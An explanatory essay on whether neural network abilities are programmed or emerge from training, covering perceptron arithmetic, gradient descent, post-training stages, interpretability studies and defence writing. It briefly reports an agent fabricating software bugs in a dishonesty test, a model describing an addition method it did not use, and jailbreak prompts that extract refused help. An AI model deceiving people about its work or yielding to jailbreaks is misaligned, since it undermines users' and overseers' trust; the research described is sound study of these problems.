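# Are the abilities of neural networks programmed, or do they emerge from training?

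## What programmers write and what training sets

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends largely on a long list of numbers, its weights. Programmers write the procedure that combines these numbers with an input to produce an output. They also write the training procedure, which compares the outputs with examples or scores them, then adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Nobody picks the weights one at a time. Networks built this way translate between languages, play Go and find flaws in software, although no one gave them rules for these tasks.

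Writers disagree about how to describe the source of a network's abilities. An ability, or capability, is a kind of task that a network can do reliably under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does it. Some hold that training produces abilities nobody wrote. Defence writers often describe networks as adaptive systems shaped by the information environment, a military term for the information surrounding a conflict and the people and systems that make and use it. Others hold that developers and their data supply the abilities. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the words "programmed" and "emerge", and watching a very small network learn something makes much of it clearer.

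### One neuron, trained twice

Take the logical operation AND. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A programmer can write the rule directly:

    if a == 1 and b == 1: return 1
    else: return 0

Anyone who reads these lines can see why the program produces its output. To make the program compute OR, where a single 1 is enough, someone has to edit the rule.

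The learned version uses one artificial neuron, of a kind that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt simulated on an IBM computer in the late 1950s and named the perceptron. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. There are three weights, because besides the two real inputs the neuron has a constant input of 1, whose weight moves the point at which the neuron switches on. Training goes through the table row by row and applies one line of arithmetic to every weight:

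w ← w + (target − output) × input

When the output is right, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. When the neuron gives 0 and should give 1, every weight whose input was 1 goes up by one. In the opposite case those weights go down by one.

Training on AND starts with weights (0, 0, 0), the constant's weight first, and takes the rows in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. On the first pass every sum is zero, so every output is 0, which is wrong only for row 11. The correction makes the weights (1, 1, 1). On the second pass row 00 gives a sum of 1 and a wrong answer, and the weights become (0, 1, 1). Row 01 also gives 1, and they become (−1, 1, 0). Row 10 gives the right answer. Row 11 gives a sum of zero, so its output is wrong again, and the weights become (0, 2, 1). The next three passes end with weights (−1, 2, 1), (−1, 2, 2) and (−2, 2, 1). On the sixth pass, after ten corrections in total,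 the neuron makes no mistakes.

Changing the target column to 0, 1, 1, 1 gives the table for OR. When the same code runs on this table from (0, 0, 0), the weights settle at (0, 1, 1) after four corrections.

| Inputs | Sum with weights (−2, 2, 1) | Output: AND | Sum with weights (0, 1, 1) | Output: OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
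| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The programmer wrote the weighted sum, the cutoff at zero, the correction rule and the starting values. The data determined the three final numbers, and therefore whether the neuron computes AND or OR. This example gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Neither operation is named in the training code, but whoever typed the target column completely determined the result, and a person who wants OR can get it by filling in four rows.

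Small choices also affect the weights. With the AND rows in reverse order, training ends at (−2, 1, 2), a different set of weights that performs the same operation. In *ICTS 4156*, a set of university lecture notes, Bunescu (2021) works through the OR table by hand with a version of the rule that counts a sum of exactly zero as a mistake, so his weights change on the first row.

The design also limits what a network can learn from any data. One example is exclusive or, where the answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Let c be the constant's weight, and a and b the other two. Row 00 requires that c be no greater than zero, and row 11 that a + b + c be no greater than zero, so a + b + 2c cannot be positive. But rows 01 and 10 require b + c and a + c to be positive, so a + b + 2c must be positive. No weights meet both conditions, however long the training. Adding a second layer of neurons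 makes a solution possible. In larger networks, the design usually favors some solutions without making others impossible. Researchers call this inductive bias, a tendency to learn some things more readily than others that is present before the network has seen any data.

### Loss and gradient descent

In a network with millions of weights, knowing only whether a neuron was right or wrong gives little indication of which weights caused a mistake. Larger networks therefore need a graded measure of error, a single number called the loss. For each weight, training calculates how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Together, these slopes make up the gradient.

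The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, a teaching program that he published in February 2026, gives a miniature case. Let L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so that L is 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, while raising b by 0.001 raises L by 0.002. To bring L down, lower both, and lower a twice as much. Gradient descent does this to every weight at once, over and over:

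w ← w − (step size) × (slope of the loss for w)

An algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one sweep backwards through the calculation. The neuron's rule is closely related to gradient descent. Without the cut at zero, and with a loss of half the square of (target − output), the slope for each weight is −(target − output) × input. Gradient descent then gives the correction used above, scaled by the step size.

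Karpathy's program applies this to a tiny language model, a network that takes in some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is the unit of text a model handles, usually a word or part of a word, but here a single letter. The data are 32,000 first names. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. At the start, the 27 tokens (the alphabet and a marker for the beginning or end of a name) are about equally likely, and the loss is about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, and the probability of the right token has typically risen from 4 per cent to 9 per cent. The program can then print names such as "karai" and "vialan".

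In English names, u tends to follow q, and three consonants in a row are rare. Nobody wrote either pattern into the code, and the trained weights reflect such patterns only as probabilities. Karpathy points out that the same code will learn to produce city names or short poems if it is trained on a file of those instead. As in the AND and OR exercise, changing the training data changes what the same code learns to do, though this model has 4,192 weights instead of three.

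### From raw text to a working assistant

Commercial language models are trained with the same loop, but on a vastly larger scale and in several stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages in unusual detail because the team released its data, its code and the intermediate weights of six models. The largest model was first pretrained to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Pretraining used most of the computing power and gave the network most of its knowledge.

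This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Karpathy calls it a document completer, as opposed to a chatbot. The K2 Team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens in a stage it calls mid-training. The task was still prediction, but the text was more carefully selected, and the longest passage the network could take in at once grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

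Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, turns a base model into a model that answers users. Developers collect example conversations, or demonstrations of a task done well, and continue training the model on them. Karpathy notes that the algorithm stays the same and only the documents change.

Reinforcement learning replaces the model answer with a score. The network produces its own attempts, a person, a program or another network scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning, and a fifth for following instructions and abstaining from answers. The team then merged their weights into one network and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another openly documented recipe, instead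 starts with supervised fine-tuning. The last of its eight stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the developers use for open-ended qualities that no program can check.

Training done after pretraining is called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes improvements in AI since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when models are used. Before that, most of the improvement had come from larger models and more data.

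Training can also have unwanted effects. The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops. There was no faulty line of code to delete, so the team gathered the looping outputs, made pairs of preferred and rejected continuations from them, and trained the models a little more on those pairs.

A trained network can pick up a task without further training. If a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, the network will often continue the pattern, even though its weights don't change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the usual name for this, in-context learning, and calls it zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot depending on the number of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model did arithmetic better with one example in the prompt than with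 none, and better still with several.

The weights were the same each time, so a claim about an ability has to state its conditions. Elicitation means getting a network to show an ability it already has, by prompting it, sampling many answers or training it a little further. Continual learning means changing the weights further after a system has gone into use.

### What people still specify

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott writes in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that engineers set the training data, the initial weights, the objective and the architecture, but typically do not control the particular mechanisms that form inside the network. For a current system, his list should also include the rewards and the system prompt.

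A network's architecture is its plan. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a component called attention lets the calculation at each token draw on the tokens before it, while further layers of neurons process each position separately. The K2 Team gave its largest model 61 layers. For three of its smaller models, it copied the depth and width of existing models in the Qwen3 family, so it did not make all of these design decisions itself. The number of layers does not specify a task, and neither does the pretraining objective, which is the same whether the text is a poem or a proof.

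Developers can aim at abilities much more directly through their choice of data. The K2 Team chose the proportions of its pretraining mix by predicting the benchmark scores each mix would give at full scale. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, meaning the team's own software pipelines generated them. The team also added records of software agents at work to the data from the start of mid-training, well before any reinforcement learning.

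Rewards shape a network even more directly, because someone must decide what counts as success. In the K2 Team's reinforcement learning, the network worked in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), used a search engine or interacted with a simulated user, and a program called a verifier scored the outcome. Data, tasks, simulators and rewards together make up the training environment, which is everything a network learns from.

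The system prompt comes last, after training. It contains standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words, and it is the closest thing in a language model to a written rule for a behaviour. But a computer executes the two-line AND program as code, whereas the system prompt is, as Karpathy says, just more tokens in the sequence. The network follows it only as reliably as training has made it follow such text.

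### How long the program is, and how large the weights

Karpathy's 200 lines produce 4,192 weights, or about 21 per line. *nanoGPT*, another small teaching program, reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a training loop of about 300 lines and a model definition of about 300 more. That version has 124 million weights, or about 200,000 per line. At forty characters a line, the code takes up about 24 kilobytes, while the weights, at two bytes each, take up about 248 megabytes, ten thousand times as much. In *nanochat*, Simon Willison describes a program of around 8,000 lines that covers a whole chat system, including the web page, and produces a model with about 561 million weights.

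The final weights of the K2 Team's largest model are about 379 billion numbers and take up 758 gigabytes. Companies keep the size of their leading systems confidential. Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the South Korean institute KAIST, cites outside estimates of 5 to 10 trillion connections for Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, and says that setting so many by hand would be impractical.

These ratios show that the contents of the weights cannot have come from the training code. The training data, which are larger than both the code and the weights, could have supplied them. The K2 Team's released training data total 21.6 terabytes, about 28 times the size of its largest model's weights, and people chose or generated that material too.

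### Three senses of "programmed" and three of "emerges"

In the strict sense, a behaviour is programmed if a person wrote instructions for it, as with the hand-written AND rule. Some people also use the word more loosely, for behaviour learned from data that a person chose. In that sense, whoever filled in the OR table programmed the neuron to compute OR. Others extend the word to chosen rewards, so that whoever wrote a verifier programmed whatever the network learned from it.

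"Emerges" also has several meanings. It can mean only that nobody wrote the behaviour by hand, which is true of everything a network learns, including the logical function AND. It can mean that the ability was unplanned, in that the developers did not set it as a target of training. Or it can refer to a threshold ability, which is near chance level in smaller networks and well above it in larger ones. Jason Wei and colleagues gave "emergent" this technical sense in 2022.

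Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find both the unplanned sense and the threshold sense of "emergence" in the research literature, and they are not satisfied with either. They argue that in complexity science, emergence requires a new, simpler description of a system that still predicts its behavior, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. Showing emergence in a network would require finding new, compressed representations inside it as well as good scores.

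Three-digit addition shows how much the answer depends on what "programmed" means. A pocket calculator adds because engineers built the procedure in. *minGPT*, another teaching program, includes a project that trains a small transformer from scratch to add numbers, so the developer chooses the skill and supplies data for it. GPT-3 was trained to predict general text, and its version with 175 billion weights got 80.2 per cent of three-digit sums right when given a few examples in the prompt. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 13 billion weights scored 8 per cent on this test and one with 6 billion scored 1 per cent. A developer can also reward correct answers to mathematical problems, as the K2 Team did in training its smallest model.

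| How the machine came to add | Written rules? | Chosen data? | Chosen rewards? | Not written by hand? | Unplanned? | Threshold of size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Small transformer trained on sums | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not shown |
| GPT-3, trained on general text | No | Only in that people picked the text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
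| Model rewarded for correct mathematics | No | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | Not shown |

So "GPT-3 was never programmed to add" is true in the strict sense, and "addition emerged in GPT-3" is true in all three senses in the table. Nobody programmed the small transformer to add either, but its developer chose the data so that it would learn to.

Programmers can plan for a model to have an ability without planning the method it will use. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on three-digit sums in which researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read digits from a language model's internal activity. The results support the idea that the model encodes digits in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and a probe built to match that shape was enough to extract them. This is closer than a test score to the evidence Krakauer and colleagues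 ask for, although knowing how the model stores digits does not fully explain how it adds them.

An ability that was unplanned in one model can also be planned in later ones. In 2020 addition was a by-product of learning to predict text. Once the GPT-3 paper had published its scores, other developers could aim for the ability, and the paper's section on arithmetic inspired the addition project in *minGPT*. The pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* include 4.46 terabytes of mathematical solutions, rewrites and dialogue. If a model adds well after training on such data, its developers planned for that ability, but nobody wrote the rule by which it adds.

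## The view that training produces abilities nobody wrote

Some researchers think the most important fact about neural networks is that nobody wrote rules for what they do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that a video-game character speaks a line because a person programmed it to, but nobody can say precisely why a language model summarising a financial document uses one word and not another. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, as people do when growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, but they cannot predict the exact structure that results.

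In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, Jeffrey reports that Josh Batson, another Anthropic researcher, also describes the models as grown. The news site Futurism quotes Batson as calling such work "very much a biological type of analysis", unlike mathematics or physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted". The book argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The chapter's companion page on the book's website concedes that AIs are code running on computers, but says they break many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this as one of the core sources of danger in the book's argument. Amodei draws a milder conclusion and asks for more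 research into how networks work inside. The neuroscientist James Giordano makes a version of the claim for defence readers.

Proponents of this view argue that nobody specifies a network's weights or can tell from the finished weights what the network will do, so people have to test it to find out what it can do. Amodei's example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. A huge number of jailbreaks are possible, and the only way to find one is by trial.

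Hardly anyone disputes the claim about specifying the weights. How well people can read the weights is a matter of degree and changes as research advances. The conclusion about testing needs a qualification, because developers often know which abilities to expect, as the K2 Team did when it chose its data mix. They still have to test how well the training worked, and a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent, since a different prompt might elicit it.

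### Is the dataset the source code?

Karpathy agreed in 2017 that nobody writes the weights, but he argued in his essay *Software 2.0* that a neural network still has source code. It consists of the dataset that defines the desired behaviour and the architecture that gives the program its rough shape. Training acts as the compiler, the tool that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. On this account, people who collect, label and clean data are programming.

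The comparison fits the AND neuron, whose four-row table states the whole task, better than it fits a language model. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the source code, so a programmer can work out from the source what the program will do with a new input. A dataset doesn't specify what the network should do with inputs it leaves out, and much of what users type is new. Karpathy saw part of this difficulty. He expected people to have to choose between a model they understand that is right 90 per cent of the time and one they don't understand that is right 99 per cent of the time. He therefore shares Amodei's view that trained networks are hard to understand, although he attributes much more of the authorship to the people who choose the data.

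### A network that adds by rotation

The best evidence that training can produce a procedure nobody wrote comes from a network small enough for researchers to analyze in detail. Neel Nanda and colleagues describe it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained the network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 70 + 60 is 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17 hours.

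The network was a transformer with a single layer, made up of four attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and 512 neurons. It received the two numbers and an equals sign as three separate tokens, and nothing in them indicated that 70 comes just before 71. There are 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and kept the rest for testing. They then studied the weights and the internal activity, and worked out the procedure the network had learned:

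1. The network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network represents that angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the positions of a and b with products such as cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which equals cos(x + y). This gives the position of a + b, as if the network had turned the circle by the first number and then by the second.
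3. For each candidate answer c it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The result is 1 when c is right, because whole turns make no difference, and less than 1 when c is wrong.
4. It adds up the scores from all the circles, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

With a single circle, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one. If k were 1, the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

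Nanda and colleagues showed that the network depended on the trigonometric procedure by removing parts of its calculation. The network could no longer add when they removed the five frequencies, but its performance did not suffer when they removed everything else.

The training code doesn't mention circles, sines or cosines, and the data consisted only of sums and their answers. Nobody gave the network the centuries-old trigonometric identities. The researchers planned for it to learn modular addition, since they chose the task and provided the right answer to every training sum, but they didn't plan the method it learned. This is also a good example of what Krakauer and colleagues require before calling something emergent, because a short description in terms of five circles replaces more than 200,000 weights and still predicts what the network does.

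The network got nearly all of its training sums right early on, but it did badly on sums it had not seen. Its score on these unseen sums rose steeply only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Anyone who watched only the test score would have reported a sudden new ability.

Inside the network the change was gradual. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do if it used only the five frequencies, and this figure improved long before the test score did. The network first memorised its training sums. It then built up the circular method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers. The training procedure included weight decay, a steady pressure that shrinks the weights, and this favoured the circular method because memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights. A person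 chose to include that pressure, and without something like it the researchers did not see the delayed generalisation. (Whether abilities appear suddenly as networks get larger is a separate question.)

The training data did not determine which method a network learned either. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different procedure for the same sums.

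A one-layer network that does one kind of sum is an easy case because researchers can run it on every possible input and compare the results with their explanation. Nobody can do that with a commercial language model.

### Tracing single answers in a large model

Single neurons in large models are hard to interpret because most respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons, which they call features, that match cleaner concepts. They found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

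Researchers next traced how features affect one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, and then, with the help of "capital", one for Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a collection of these traces in 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku from parts that are easier to interpret, traced the calculation through it, and changed the activity in the original model to see whether its answers changed as the trace predicted.

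One trace followed the sum 36 + 59. Some features estimated the total, while others identified its last digit as 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. People often write such explanations, and the model had evidently learned to give one without using that method.

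In another trace, the model was writing a rhyming poem. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model ended the line in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". Pretraining rewards only the prediction of the next token, and nobody specified that the model should plan. But a network predicts rhyming verse better if it takes the end of the line into account, so the training objective favored learning some planning.

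These traces explain particular answers. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network also only approximates the original model. Their changes to the original model are stronger evidence than the diagrams, because they show that the model used the planned word.

### A shared workspace

The most ambitious claim of this kind comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), which reports that Anthropic's Claude models keep a small set of concepts available for many different uses, while most of their processing does not involve these concepts. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many parts of the brain can read. The researchers take no position on whether the models have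 experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, relies on slopes like those in gradient descent, but these slopes measure how the network's final activity would change if the activity at an earlier layer changed slightly:

J = average of (change in final activity) ÷ (change in activity at the earlier layer)

J is an average over a thousand prompts, so it reflects what a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say in general, at that moment or later in the text. When the researchers multiply a layer's activity by J and then apply the model's output step, they get a ranked list of words. They call the patterns the lens picks out the J-space.

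The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a user asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears on the list partway through the calculation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that all four calculations use the same pattern.

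While the model processed a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish did not depend on the pattern it used to answer questions about the language.

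Gurnee and colleagues also divided the activity for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a part outside it. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped in another item before it answered. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the part inside the J-space, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside, adjusted to the same strength.

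Anthropic says that nobody designed or programmed the J-space, and that it was already there in the pretrained model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, agree. They note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the architecture doesn't separate a workspace from the rest of the network and that training doesn't explicitly promote one. They think it appears because it is useful for flexible planning. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments give stronger evidence for what the workspace does than for why training produced it.

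The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of the lists. They built the lens to find what the model might output, so it is unsurprising that its readings match the output. The experiments on multi-step reasoning are therefore more informative.

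Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, adds in the same commentary that the lens finds the variables a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them. His own study of modular addition showed more in that respect, since he and his colleagues recovered the procedure itself. His group tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and reproduced the core findings, some of them weakly. The group could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments, and Nanda thinks its mistakes or the weaker model could be the reason.

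### What the word "grown" leaves out

Trott has used the "grown" metaphor himself but has mixed feelings about it. He likes that "grow" can describe what a gardener does as well as what a plant does, so the word still allows for human involvement. But he objects that the metaphor doesn't clarify what researchers fail to understand, or why. He says they don't know which abilities to expect from training on text, and although they can know the value of every weight, they don't know how the weights produce the behaviour.

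He offers a different comparison. Suppose engineers build a machine of cogs and levers and train it to give off particular patterns of exhaust fumes. It learns to do so, and they discover that it has also learned to drive. They have some ideas about why and are slowly working out which cogs do what.

One reviewer of a manuscript by Trott disputed that there is a gap, objecting that researchers already know, more or less, how these models work. Researchers know the arithmetic and have a general account of what each kind of component does. Trott replies that neither is enough to identify which components produce a given behaviour. The modular addition study supports him, because finding the circles took a good deal of work even with complete access to a very small network.

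People who use the metaphor can reply that a fuller version answers Trott's complaint. In a footnote, Amodei says that a gardener chooses the water, the light, the trellis and the species. His list for a network is close to Trott's, and it also leaves out the rewards. But researchers can do things with a network that a gardener cannot do with a plant. They can copy it exactly, measure every part of it, and replace one of its concepts with another halfway through a calculation. "Grown" fairly describes how the weights come about, but it makes networks sound harder to study than they are.

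### Unwritten, unpredicted and unowned

Some people infer that if nobody wrote an ability, nobody could have predicted it. The workspace is a useful test of this inference because experts disagreed about how surprising it was. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness write in the external commentary that neither they nor Anthropic's team had expected these results. Nanda says he already suspected something of the kind. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere, and if many parts of the network need the same concept, it is efficient to store it in a common form. He wrote this after seeing the findings, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted them in detail.

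Gurnee and colleagues then predicted that, if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. To test this, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task, but did not train it on the behaviour itself. In a test built around software bugs that an agent had fabricated, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they suppressed the ethics-related patterns that the training had added, the score rose again to 0.22. Nanda points out that other theories could also have suggested this experiment, but the researchers did predict how a new kind of training would affect a structure that nobody had designed.

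Researchers can therefore predict some aspects of an ability but not others. Nanda and colleagues could expect their small network to learn to add, because they trained it to add, but they could not have told from the data that it would use those five frequencies. Anyone who calls an ability unpredictable should say whether they mean that it appeared at all, when it appeared, or how it works.

The conclusion that nobody is responsible is weaker still. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a serious case for it in 2004, arguing that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because a manufacturer cannot fairly be blamed for behaviour it cannot predict or control. His argument has some force when nobody could have foreseen the harm. But a developer that knows it cannot predict its product's behaviour also knows that releasing it is risky, and it can test further, restrict the product's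 use or wait. Amodei treats this ignorance as a reason for more care. He mentions that lenders cannot use opaque models for some mortgage assessments, because the law requires them to explain their decisions.

A Canadian tribunal was similarly firm in 2024. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that Air Canada is responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay.

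## How defence writers describe trained networks

Armed forces want to use trained networks for work where a wrong answer can kill people, such as identifying targets and reading intercepted messages. Writers who advise them have a practical reason to ask where a network's abilities come from, because an officer responsible for a system needs to know how well anyone can predict what it will do. Official guides make fairly modest claims about the origin of these abilities, and some recent essays make much stronger ones.

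### Rules that people type and rules that training produces

Greg Allen, then chief of strategy and communications at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote *Understanding AI Technology* (2020) for officers and managers without a technical background. Following DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he divides AI into handcrafted knowledge and machine learning.

In a handcrafted system, programmers and subject experts write a long list of rules, each giving the output for a certain input. Examples include tax software and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for which grandmasters helped turn their expertise into code. In machine learning, an algorithm generates the rules from examples. Allen writes that such systems to a large extent "program themselves", but adds that people still choose the algorithms and data, format the data, set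 the learning parameters and sort out problems. The phrase is figurative, since people also write the training procedure.

Most of Allen's warnings concern data. If developers train a network to find vehicles, but only on satellite images of deserts, he expects it to do worse with the same vehicles on grassland, in a city or on tundra. Performance also tends to decline over the years unless developers retrain the system on newer data. Allen's network stays the same while the world changes, which is almost the reverse of the adaptive machine in some later defence writing.

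Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* explains why researchers might train a network instead of writing rules. Suppose an analyst needs many pictures of refugees. Such pictures often show crowds, but so do pictures of football matches and nightclubs. People can easily tell them apart but would struggle to write down how. Researchers can instead label examples and train a network on them. A network trained on labelled photos of pets, for example, can then recognise pets in new photos. But the article calls such networks "statistical pattern recognizers", and mentions that a minuscule change to a picture of a panda can make a network label it a monkey.

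Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, borrows Allen's distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), a paper on buying and building military AI. Johnson writes that a machine-learning system "emerges" from learning on its training data, and that such systems depend wholly on that data. The two statements are compatible, because "emerges" here means only that nobody wrote the rules by hand.

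Johnson treats unforeseen outputs as an engineering problem. Engineers usually validate a system before it goes into service, but if it keeps learning, they may have to continue checking it during operations. She points out that military data can be secret, expensive or missing, so a navy may have to hold a fleet exercise or a war game to get any. A developer in that position has to decide in some detail what the network will learn from.

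### Giordano's machine with a history

James Giordano directs a centre on disruptive technology and future warfare at the National Defense University in Washington. *Beyond Mechanistic Control* (Giordano, 2025) gives his personal views on neuromorphic AI, which is designed to work more like the brain than ordinary software does. He writes that the capabilities and limits of such systems are products of a complex history "rather than direct results of explicit programming". He supports this with three ideas about causation from the study of the brain.

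Criterial causation means that a system acts when its input meets criteria that depend on its weights and thresholds. Giordano's example is an unmanned vehicle looking for a target. A mechanistic system would match what it sees against preset visual cues. A criterial system would combine video, intercepted communications, patterns of behaviour, the surroundings and the mission, and would act only if the combination met its criteria. This description fits neural networks in general, even the AND neuron, so it does little to distinguish neuromorphic systems.

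Historical causation means that what a system does now depends on everything that has happened to it, including its training data and its experience in earlier deployments. Giordano says this would give it a kind of "institutional memory" that people might find hard to audit, modify or reset. Every trained network depends on its training data, but earlier deployments affect it only if its weights keep changing in use. Whether any weapon in service learns this way is a separate question. Resetting may be easier than he suggests, because on ordinary digital hardware the weights are a file, and an operator who has saved an earlier copy can restore it. Finding out which experience caused which change would be much harder.

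With semantic causation, a system responds to what information means in its context. An intercepted message might be routine in one situation and a sign of attack in another. Evaluators can test for this by keeping the message fixed and changing the context. Ordinary language models already pass easy versions of the test. Giordano adds that a system may interpret a message differently from a person, which is a good reason to run such tests on cases where experts have agreed on the answer.

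Giordano is mostly describing systems he expects. He writes that military AI to date has worked on "relatively linear mechanistic principles", with input A leading to process B and then to output C. Trained networks with fixed weights only partly fit his description of future systems. Nobody wrote the rules such a network uses, so his remark about explicit programming applies to it, but it doesn't learn in the field. The Pentagon already had some of these networks, since the foreword to Allen's primer mentions a machine-learning project on surveillance video that had begun more than three years earlier. Giordano's essay combines an established fact about training with a forecast about learning in the field, and the fact is not evidence for the forecast.

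He advises starting with intelligence analysis and decision support, leaving the final decision to people, and allowing more autonomy only as experience with the systems grows. In *The Logos and Limits of Artificial Cognition* (2025), Annett and Giordano also warn against reading too much into AI's resemblance to people. They worry that AI "may be mistaken for us".

The systems then about to enter service were more conventional. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) discuss a plan to put commercial language models such as xAI's Grok on the classified and unclassified networks of the Department of War, the current name of the Department of Defense. They describe AI systems as "epistemic actors" because they filter the information that reaches commanders and influence which options commanders consider. This claim is about the systems'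 effect on commanders and would also hold for a handcrafted system, since a ranked list of targets can steer a decision whether handwritten rules or trained weights produced the ranking. Annett and Giordano want responsibility for the decision to stay with the command.

The information environment can affect a network in turn through its training data, through its prompts or through continual learning. A writer who calls networks "adaptive systems shaped by their information environment" should say which route is meant, because a false report in a prompt affects the answers given with that prompt, while false material in the training data could affect answers to many users for as long as the weights are in use. (How easily an outsider could arrange this is a question for later.)

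### Teaching a model to think like an enemy

John James and Alia Brahimi want AI that can simulate how a particular adversary reasons, so that commanders can anticipate the adversary's moves and avoid escalating a conflict by accident. In *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare* (2025), an article for the Atlantic Council, they distinguish two modes of reasoning. "Taught consciousness" covers facts, structured learning and procedure. "Nurtured consciousness" comes from culture, history, trauma, identity and emotion. They acknowledge that the terms are their own and not standard in AI.

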